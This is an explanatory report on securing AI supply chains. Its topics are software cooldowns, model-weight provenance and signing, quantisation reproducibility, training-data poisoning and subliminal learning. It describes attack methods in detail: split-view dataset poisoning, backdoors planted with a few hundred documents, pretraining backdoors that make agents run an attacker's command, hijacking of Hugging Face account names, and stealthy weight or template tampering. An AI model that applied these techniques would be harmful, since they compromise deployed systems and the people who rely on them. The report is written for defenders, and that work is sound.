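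A seven-day quarantine would be sensible for the insurer's software packages and its email tool, but not for the data feed, because every repair price would reach the assistant a week late. Each data delivery can instead stay in quarantine until the automated tests finish.

Setting a cooldown takes minutes, but there are many ways around it. Nesbitt counted at least fourteen names for the option across tools and found no sign of it in some widely used ones, such as Maven and Gradle. A delay in an update tool doesn't stop a programmer, or a coding agent, from installing a package directly. For one type of component, Dependabot also counts from the day the author saved the code rather than the day it was released, so code that is 100 days old can pass a seven-day check the day after its release.

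The quarantine area can close most of these gaps. The insurer lets only the fetcher reach public registries, and the fetcher starts the waiting period when it first encounters a file's hash. If an attacker adds a new file to an old release, the file has a new hash, so it still has to wait.

### Late patches and free riders

Waiting also delays fixes. Willison supports cooldowns but concedes that when an update closes a security hole, every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit it. The usual answer is to exempt security fixes. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and PyPI advises anyone who sets a cooldown to scan for known vulnerabilities as well, so that urgent fixes aren't delayed.

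The security exemption depends on somebody publishing a notice that the old version is vulnerable. If a maintainer fixes a vulnerability without announcing it, the fix will wait with the routine updates. The critical notes in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) also mention the drawback of late bug fixes, which the security exemption doesn't cover. A delay of a few days still seems worthwhile for most organisations, provided somebody reads the security notices for the software they run.

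Another complaint is that a cooldown works only because other people don't use one. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls those who install early "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited seven days, the argument goes, everyone would be exposed to the malware on the eighth. The essay proposes an upload queue instead, in which the registry holds each release before distributing it. Debian, a version of Linux, has long had something similar. New packages enter an unstable branch and usually spend 2 to 10 days there before they move to the testing branch.

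Replying in a discussion that carlana opened on the essay, Woodruff accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says their users rely on security companies, which scan new releases because they profit from finding malware first. He counts the LiteLLM attack among those that such companies caught.

LiteLLM doesn't fit his argument well. Integrity360 reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware after it crashed their system, and Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* also attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware launch endless copies of itself. Better-written malware might have stayed available longer. The Telnyx case, three days later, fits better, because a group of trusted reporters flagged the malware and triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine. GitHub's database also gained more than 6,500 notices of malicious npm packages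 in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day, which is hard to explain by victims' complaints alone. Universal cooldowns would probably delay some discoveries but not stop them altogether.

An organisation with a quarantine area can fetch a release on the first day and examine it during the cooldown. If it finds malware, it can report it, which benefits other people. Examining releases in this way partly answers the objection in Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a cooldown doesn't inspect anything. The objection is correct, although Sonatype sells a product that does the inspecting.

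### Backdoors that outlast the wait

Waiting helps only if something happens in the meantime that people can notice. The LiteLLM malware ran at once on thousands of machines and contacted an outside server. Scanners and users have much less to find in a backdoor while it stays dormant. GitHub says a cooldown does little against such code, or against sabotage by a project's own maintainer. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware as cooldowns become more common.

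The xz-utils attackers spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before planting their code. Even a 14-day wait would have ended about three weeks before the disclosure, which followed from an engineer happening to investigate slow logins.

Sometimes the malicious code doesn't exist yet when the tests take place. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in January 2026, in which a harmless script required a package but did not fix its version. A reviewer could not have found the malicious code, because the attacker would publish the malicious version of the package only after the review, and the script would fetch it the next time it ran. Fixing the version of every dependency prevents this and takes very little work. If someone has missed one, the script's attempt to fetch it will fail during testing, because the test machines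 are offline.

The case for a cooldown is even weaker for model weights. The evidence above comes from software packages, whose behaviour is visible when they run and which several companies scan commercially. A backdoored model can answer normally for months because nobody has typed the trigger. Wide use doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a problem either. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* mentions a malicious repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that reached 244,000 downloads before anyone intervened. The insurer could quarantine its quantised model for a year and learn nothing new about it unless somebody tested that same copy and published the results.

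## Checking the origin of model weights

The insurer learns almost nothing about its quantised model by waiting, so its engineers have to look for evidence of where the file came from. They should begin with the easy checks: confirming who runs the publisher's account, fixing the exact version, choosing a file format that can't run code, scanning the files, and verifying the signature if there is one. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* sets out a similar sequence, with published checksums (hashes) in place of signatures. It tells users to stop if they can't trace a model's origin and training data.

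### The account and the commit

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the account name and the model name. Anyone can open an account whose name resembles a laboratory's, so it is safer to start from the laboratory's own website and follow its link to the account. The Oxford checklist also recommends looking for a verified-organisation mark and a steady history of uploads. It warns against treating a high download count as evidence that a model is safe.

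Someone else can also take over a genuine account name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that when an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again and upload a model at the old address. Any program that fetches the model by name then downloads the new account holder's file. The risk is harder to notice when the original model has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so downloads keep working normally until somebody registers the abandoned name and breaks the redirect.

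Unit 42 tested the takeover on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. In each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code and gained access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names that someone else could take over. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models, but Unit 42 says the problem remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

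The remedy is to pin the commit. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository and gives every saved version an identifier called a commit hash. If a download request includes that hash, an impostor's repository can't supply that version, so the download fails. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in private storage, which the insurer's internal registry already provides. Pinning only keeps the version the same, so it doesn't protect against a model that was already malicious when it was pinned.

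### File formats and scanners

Some model files can carry code that runs when somebody loads the file. The best-known example is pickle, a general format for saving Python objects. The Oxford checklist treats files ending in .pkl, .pt, .pth or .bin as higher risk for this reason. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed in 2022, stores the weights as plain data. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation and describes it as guaranteeing no remote code execution.

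*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of about two million Hugging Face models, found that only 6.6% of the models released with weights used safetensors, although it had been the default since 2023. A survey that size includes many models that hardly anyone uses, so the share among popular models may be much higher. Safetensors files still need some care, because their repositories may also contain scripts, and the format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

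Hugging Face runs several malware scanners on uploaded files and displays the most severe result as a single label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that malicious test files were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported their format, while some harmless files were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a feature that attackers can abuse. Using the most severe result means that one scanner can catch malware that another misses, but a false alarm from any scanner also affects the label.

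Monitoring what a model does as it loads can catch files that those scanners miss. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used a detector of this kind and found malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's own scanner had not flagged. At least eight came from one account, had titles presenting them as tests of ways to bypass the scanner, and had never been downloaded. Another had 43 downloads within 11 hours. These cases don't show how often an ordinary download is malicious.

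The insurer should therefore do its own scan and test run in quarantine, regardless of the site's label, and count the scan as failed if the scanner can't read the file type.

### How model signing works

A signature can connect the files to their publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a standard way to sign a model, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. A large model usually comes as many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. OMS covers them all with one signature:

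1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it belongs to the expected publisher.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

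If someone alters a weights file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If they alter the manifest to fit, the signature fails.

The publisher can sign with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key or Sigstore. Sigstore is a set of free signing tools and services that ties the signature to an identity the publisher already has, such as a company login, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a long-lived key. It also records each signing in a public log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A publisher that watches the log can notice signatures that someone else made in its name.

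The user has to specify whose signature to accept, or an impostor's valid signature would pass. The check should also require the expected model name and version, because an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known fault (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*).

Publishers sometimes sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files released with them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these unsigned files, which change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs would prevent that attack. OMS already allows this, so the weakness is in how publishers use it.

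*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it. Google, which helped develop the signing software, acknowledges that the guarantee a signature provides assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

### Who signs today

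NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC catalogue when it publishes them. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which identity to check, but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF also lists Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, as having integrated the standard, but the integration it describes is a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing would save authors work, but it couldn't detect a change made between training and upload.

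Fewer tools exist for users. Kliukovkin reports that they still have to check signatures by hand when they put a model into service. He has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models on a cluster, but the proposal was still under review when he described it.

CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition whose members include Google and Microsoft, divides model signing into three levels. The basic level protects a model's files. The second links each model to the models and data it derives from, and the third adds signed claims that software can compare with an organisation's policy. A signature from NVIDIA or IBM on a set of files provides the basic level, but tracing a quantised copy back to its original requires the second.

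### What hashing costs

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB if each parameter is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). Hashing it at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. A copy at 4 bits per parameter would be about 35 GB and take about 18 seconds.

Hashing can take much longer on slow storage. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB in 37 minutes on a cloud machine whose disk handled roughly 0.13 GB per second. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it after the download, which meant reading it all again, added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The insurer's fetcher should therefore compute the hash during the download.

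Checking a model only at download can't detect changes that an insider later makes to the stored file. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes checking the model each time it loads, on the graphics processor that will run it. Sentry divides the weights into small blocks, hashes many at once and combines the results until one hash remains. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor, with the biggest gains for hash functions that ordinary processors have no special instructions for. For SHA-256, a common function that they do have special instructions for, it was at most 30 times as fast.

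The largest model in those tests, GPT2-XL, has only about 1.6 billion parameters, and hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds. Sentry combines hashes in its own way, so the publisher has to sign a hash computed by the same method. Using Sentry is worthwhile for a company that loads models constantly, but the insurer restarts its assistant only occasionally, so a minute or so for an ordinary hash is acceptable.

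### Why the original's signature doesn't cover a copy

The laboratory's signature covers the hashes of its own files. Quantisation replaces the original weights with short codes and a scale for each block, so the quantised copy contains different bytes and has a different hash. The insurer could verify the original and then run a file that the laboratory has never seen.

A stranger who quantises a model can validly sign the copy even if it contains a backdoor. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) therefore argue that somebody has to check the copy by repeating the quantisation from the signed original and getting the same result. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantisation among the steps that repeat exactly, but Liu and Tsai found that this is true only if the person repeating it knows details that publishers rarely record.

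Their study began with the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models that people run on their own computers with a program called llama.cpp. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai examined one file from each and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
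- the version of the quantising program
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind that program

None of the 198 recorded all four. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of them (75%), or for 111 (56%) if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision weights. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler or processor type used to build it.

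The result of zero needs careful interpretation because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have met that condition through its own metadata. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this and distinguish a copy with an incomplete record from one that nobody can reproduce. They tried to rebuild some of the copies to see how much the missing details mattered.

### Rebuilding the copies

The main trial used four of the 198 repositories, all from one publisher. Each supplied a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file, eight in total. Liu and Tsai compared the rebuilt weights bit for bit with the published ones.

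| Information used | Files reproduced, of eight |
|---|---|
| Model card and the files it points to | 1 |
| The same, plus the recipe and compiler setting, on an x86 processor | 7 |
| The same, plus the recipe and compiler setting, on an Arm processor | 5 |

The recipe, which Liu and Tsai could read from the finished file, lists the precision used for each part of the model. The publisher had stored some parts at a higher precision than the standard 4-bit setting, but this wasn't on the model card. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 published versions on an x86 processor. They reproduced all 23 with the recipe, but none from the type named on the card.

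The compiler setting affects rounding. When a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it can round once at the end or after each step. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale chosen for a block of weights and therefore the codes stored in it.

The one file that failed on both processors came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the machine it is built on. None of six different builds reproduced it. For another model from IBM's Granite family, Liu and Tsai reproduced the 8-bit file from the model card alone and the 4-bit file once they used the recipe.

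Calibration was harder to reproduce. Recomputing one calibration file from the same sample text produced 186 entries, none of which matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file, not just a description of how it was made.

Changing one compiler setting fixes much of the rounding problem. With the change, both test platforms produced identical files in all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared on a recent release. It worsened one model's score on a text-prediction test by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. llama.cpp didn't use the changed setting by default in September 2026. Publishers would still need to record the release, recipe and calibration file, and sign that record.

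### What a near match can hide

A verifier who can't reproduce the exact file might accept a very close match, assuming that rounding explains the differences. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this policy would let through. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, harmless rounding differences affected 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit version and moved most of them very slightly. Changing a randomly chosen 4-bit code by one step moved its weight about 20 times as far.

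A detector based on that difference flagged every tampered model in which random changes affected at least 0.2% of the weights. It raised no false alarm on the five pairs of honest builds used to set its threshold, or on one published file held back as a test. But fewer changes, up to about two million in this model, could go undetected.

An attacker who chooses changes carefully can alter a model's answers without being detected by statistical checks. Liu and Tsai made small edits to the numbers that represent a single word in a model's vocabulary. The edits changed the model's answer on two of three test prompts, and none of their statistical checks detected them. After one edit, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A near match between a copy's weights and the original's is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the copy.

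An exact match is much stronger, but in this trial it covers only the weights. GGUF files also contain a chat template, which formats the conversation for the model, and an attacker can put a backdoor there. Liu and Tsai took the template from the published file and did not rebuild it, so a user should compare it with the laboratory's version separately.

The original model could also be malicious. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation, and a faithful rebuild would reproduce the backdoor. Some defences round the weights differently to disrupt such attacks, but the weights then no longer match the expected hash.

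The study's evidence is narrow for a claim about the whole market. All the rebuilt copies came from one publisher, the original models had at most 7 billion parameters, and every rebuild used llama.cpp on CPUs. Other quantisation methods run on GPUs and may not produce exactly the same file each time.

### Attested training runs

Training runs don't repeat exactly, so a trusted party has to observe the original run rather than check it by repeating it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this, described in *AIBoMGen*. A developer submits data, a starting model and settings, but can't run any code on the training machine. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs an AI bill of materials that lists the hashes. Anyone with the platform's public key can verify this record and compare a file with its listed hash.

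Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average for training jobs that lasted between 13 seconds and about four minutes. The researchers call the overhead negligible, which is true for those jobs, but hashing the data for a large language model would take much longer. The platform is a proof of concept and supports only certain TensorFlow tasks, mainly sorting items into categories and predicting numbers. It also accepts poisoned data if its format is valid.

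The buyer still has to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. Other projects, such as Atlas and AICert, use security hardware to attest to the run. This reduces how much the buyer must trust the operator, but it ties the system to particular equipment, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some of the protected processors involved. For now, a deployer is more likely to get a signed record for a small model it trains itself than for a large one it downloads.

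### Testing for an undisclosed base model

Many publishers don't name the model they started from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found a base model listed for 29.6% and a training dataset for 7.1%. Some models with no base model listed may have been trained from scratch, but the empty field doesn't show which ones.

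A lineage test compares the weights of a suspected parent and child model, part by part, to check whether one was trained from the other. Further training usually leaves a model's weights fairly close to their starting values. Two models trained separately from random starting points don't have this similarity, even if they share a design.

To check a quantised copy, the tester first multiplies the codes by their scales to recover approximate weights, which should be close to the original's. A publisher can try to hide a model's origin by rearranging its internal units, which doesn't change its answers, so a careful test has to allow for such rearrangement.

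If the weights aren't available, the tester can send both models the same unusual prompts and compare the answers. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained on another's answers can imitate it without sharing any weights. In either case, a match suggests where a model came from but can't rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai's edited model, for instance, remained almost identical to its parent.

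### Looking for backdoors

Malware scanners look for dangerous code, but a model's weights can contain a backdoor without any such code. Poisoned training data can create one. Backdoor scanners examine the model's behaviour instead. Some search for a short piece of text that abruptly changes the output, while others look for unusual patterns inside the model as it processes different inputs. No scanner can try every possible input, so a clean result means only that the scanner didn't find the kinds of backdoor it looks for.

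Before relying on a scanner, engineers need to know how many backdoored models it misses and how many clean ones it flags. Scanner developers typically measure this on backdoors they planted themselves, but a real attacker may use a different method.

Even a scanner that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 10 models in a collection of 10,000 have a backdoor, it would catch nine of them but also flag about 500 clean models, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

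Such a scanner can still be useful to a buyer. If several copies of a model are available, rejecting a clean one does little harm. Missing a backdoor is more serious, especially since the engineers might skip other checks after a clean result. After a clean scan, they should continue testing the model on their own claims, and they still need evidence of its origin.

### Models behind a supplier's interface

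When a company rents a model, the weights stay on the supplier's computers, so the customer can't hash them, scan them or verify their signature. The closest substitute for a pinned file is a dated version, which is a model name that the supplier promises to keep attached to one release. With a general name such as "latest", the supplier can switch to a new model at any time.

A dated name is still only a promise, so the contract should define what it covers. The supplier might keep the weights fixed but change the precision, the safety filters or its own hidden instructions, any of which can affect the answers. The insurer could ask for:

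- a statement of which changes require a new version name
- notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version, with enough time to test the replacement
- the name of the company that trained the model, and of any other company that modified it
- prompt notice if the supplier discovers tampering

The same questions apply to models in cloud catalogues, because the supplier may have taken them from a public site. Unit 42 found that Vertex AI showed a green check mark on models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The mark meant Google had verified that the model would deploy, which is easy to mistake for a check on its origin. A customer should ask which commit the supplier copied and whether the supplier keeps its own copy.

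The customer can also test for unannounced changes by running the same cases every week. If a model gets 84% of 500 cases right, random variation would typically shift its score by no more than about 1.6 percentage points. A fall of five points between two weeks would be hard to explain by chance, and a fall like GPT-4's on prime numbers would be obvious. Such tests can detect a change, but the supplier has to explain what changed.

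### The insurer's result

Suppose the insurer's original model has 70 billion parameters, its laboratory signs its releases, and the stranger's copy is a 4-bit GGUF file. The checks might turn out as follows.

| Check | Result for the stranger's copy |
|---|---|
| Account | Two years of uploads, but no real name and no link to the laboratory |
| Commit | Pinned, so later changes can't enter unseen |
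| Format | GGUF, which stores weights and settings but no program to run on loading |
| Malware scan | No warnings |
| Signature | None on the copy; the laboratory's covers only the original |
| Rebuild | No match; the card omits the recipe and the calibration file is missing |
| Lineage test | Weights close to the original's, so the title is probably accurate |

These results fit an honest hobbyist who kept poor records and a careful attacker equally well, so the maker's identity stays unresolved and the copy stays in quarantine. The Oxford checklist leads to the same decision more directly, since its advice is to avoid re-uploaded copies unless someone has validated them separately.

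The insurer's engineers would do better to download the laboratory's original, verify the signature and quantise the model themselves on a rented machine than to investigate the stranger any further. They need to save the llama.cpp release, build settings, recipe and any calibration file so that someone else can repeat the work, and then record the new file's hash. This requires a 140 GB download, some rented computing time and a new round of tests.

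The insurer lists the new copy in the inventory as a separate component, with the laboratory as the maker of the original and itself as the maker of the copy. A signature from a known key, which is grade 3 evidence, supports the claim about the original, and the insurer's own records support the claim about the copy. The insurer still has to trust the laboratory and the quantising software, but it no longer depends on someone it can't identify.

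## Checking training data and retrieval data

The insurer can tell from the laboratory's signature who released its model, but not who wrote the text the model learned from. A training set usually combines the work of many authors, most of whom don't know anyone has collected it. The web pages it came from can change at any time, and each company that handles the data may remove duplicates, translate it or cut it into pieces. A hash of the finished set covers only the result, so anyone tracing the data's origin needs a record that began much earlier.

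Retrieval data comes from just as many hands, and the insurer's feed also changes every day.

### Datasets made of web addresses

Some of the largest image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions. Such datasets leave out the images, usually because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the curator compiled the list.

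Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit that delay. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and control what every address on it returns. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar list called COYO-700M. The researchers named this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. Even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000.

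Their second attack used Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit that article just beforehand. The change stays in the snapshot even if editors undo it within minutes. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

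The researchers didn't poison anything, and they found no sign that anyone else had used the first attack. Their search also showed that such an attack would be hard to notice, because so many images change anyway. About 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed within five months of its release, and none of the changes they sampled looked malicious.

Curators can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. Six datasets added such hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. For older lists, this check can reject most of the downloaded images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatched images had probably just been resized or recompressed, but a hash can't distinguish those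 from poisoned ones. A user who wants both safety and a full dataset needs a copy saved at the time of collection.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested a delay much like the cooldown for software packages. Holding the snapshot for a day before release would give editors time to undo about 90% of the bad edits they eventually catch, compared with about 50% after five minutes.

### How few documents an attacker needs

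A study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute found that larger training sets were not harder to poison. For years, researchers had measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger sets were harder to attack, because even 0.01% of ten billion documents is a million documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

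The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

This backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. But they saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

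Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether a backdoor can survive later training. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts for one kind of trigger, and on 10.5% for another. Its average score on standard benchmarks after the first stage was 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model, so a buyer would not have noticed the backdoor from benchmarks alone.

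That success required far more than 250 documents. By the researchers' figures, 0.1% of their training text was about 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500, with the weaker trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither number is precise. The study is good evidence that later training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents are enough to take over an agent.

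There is less evidence of real attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says adversaries are already poisoning training data, but its case study does not name a victim.

### What reading a sample can find

Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and staff read 10,000 chosen at random. One document in 40,000 is bad, so on average they would find a quarter of a document. The chance that they miss all 250 is

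(1 − 1/40,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.78

which leaves about a 22% chance of seeing even one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to read about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise a poisoned document when they see it. The more effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments looked like ordinary technical writing. If readers recognised only half of the poisoned documents, their chance of finding one would fall to about 12%.

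Software can scan every document, but it has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. A filter that catches 90% would reduce 250 poisoned documents to 25, but an attacker who expected this could plant 2,500 and still get 250 through. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would discard about 100,000 out of 10 million.

Inspection works much better when staff know where each document came from. Suppose the records show 20 unfamiliar sources with 10,000 documents each, and all 250 poisoned documents came from one of them. Reading 100 documents from each source, 2,000 in total, gives about a 92% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. Staff can then remove everything from that source, including the poisoned documents they haven't read. Without a record of origin, finding one poisoned document wouldn't help them find the other 249.

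Knowing where data came from doesn't guarantee that it is clean, because an attacker can spread malicious documents across many sources or edit a trusted one such as Wikipedia. But inspecting the data can't replace checking its origin, because even a large random sample will probably miss a few hundred malicious documents in a very large collection.

### Building a training set with a traceable origin

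The most detailed official advice on this is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The insurer doesn't train a model from scratch, but it might later fine-tune one on its own claims letters. The sample text for its quantised model's calibration file, if it uses one, is also a small dataset that needs a record. For either set, the insurer could follow a procedure that combines the guidance with the quarantine rules:

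1. **List the sources.** Before collecting anything, staff record each source's owner and address, how they will collect from it and why they trust it.
2. **Hash each item at collection.** The fetcher handles each item like any other download. If the curator has published a hash, the fetcher also compares it with its own and discards the item if they differ.
3. **Log every transformation.** A lasting change, such as removing names or cropping an image, creates a new entry and leaves the original in place. The person who made the change signs it. The entry should also give the program's version and settings and the hashes of the files before and after.
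4. **Record the licence.** Staff save a dated copy of the terms, because a website can change them later. They check that the terms allow training and allow the insurer to keep a copy, since without one it can't show later what it used.
5. **Filter the data.** Programs remove duplicates, malware and statistical oddities, and they log what they removed and why. If most rejections come from one source, someone should investigate that source before using the rest of its material.
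6. **Release one fixed version.** After approval, the insurer signs a list of every item and its hash. The training program checks that signature before it starts and stops if the check fails.

If the database fails the check in the last step, NSA says the organisation should abort the training run and audit the whole database for changes.

Most of the cost is storage, because the insurer keeps the originals alongside the processed copies. That cost is trivial for several thousand letters. For a web crawl, the record would be enormous and many sources would have no identifiable owner. NSA suggests accepting an item from a crawl only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison them all. It recommends that organisations without the resources for proper checks avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

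The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. But five months later, Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made very little difference when the poisoned examples were mixed in at random. They also found that further training on clean data alone could weaken a backdoor, so clean data may still help when used that way.

Buyers should also be careful with the certificates that the guidance suggests requiring from data and model providers. These state that a product is free from "known compromised data", and a provider who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign that. A more useful certificate would list the sources, describe the filters and give test results for them. The guidance also mentions this as the ideal.

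Few standards can carry a dataset's history from one company to the next. The guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a photograph or other file. These can record who made the file, which tools they used and how they edited it, but don't show whether the content is true. The CycloneDX and SPDX formats can hold the dataset's entry in an AIBOM. In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre said that more complete lineage tracking, which would show every change since a dataset's creation, was still in development. The insurer therefore has to keep its own log and ask its suppliers for theirs.

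### Data written by another model

Many training sets now include text that a model wrote, and a model may also have paraphrased, translated or tidied the text that people wrote. This matters because a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text never mentions that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiments. Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on to their students.

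Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs with ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love dolphins and asked it to paraphrase sentences on other subjects as faithfully as possible. Filters discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning or used words related to the animal. A student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins. Of the five animals tested, two showed a strong effect, two a weak one and one no clear effect.

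Researchers still disagree about how widely this applies. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The eight-task experiment also used LoRA, so it can't show whether the effect occurs without it. Gisler and colleagues' results can't show this either, because the models were trained through OpenAI's service and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method. Most of the evidence also comes from teachers and students that started as the same model, and results for different models are mixed.

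The effect doesn't seem to grow without limit. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with repeated rounds of training on model output. Seven traits faded or held steady except in rare runs, where they grew and the model's writing got worse.

Deployers can't detect the trait by reading the data. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it doesn't reliably filter out the effect. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly. They haven't tested this remedy, but it needs few resources and doesn't depend on settling the dispute about LoRA.

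The record for model-written data should therefore include:

- the exact version of the model that wrote or rewrote the text
- the full instructions it received, including any system prompt
- the original text, if the model was paraphrasing or translating
- the filters applied afterwards
- the results of tests on that model, run with the same instructions

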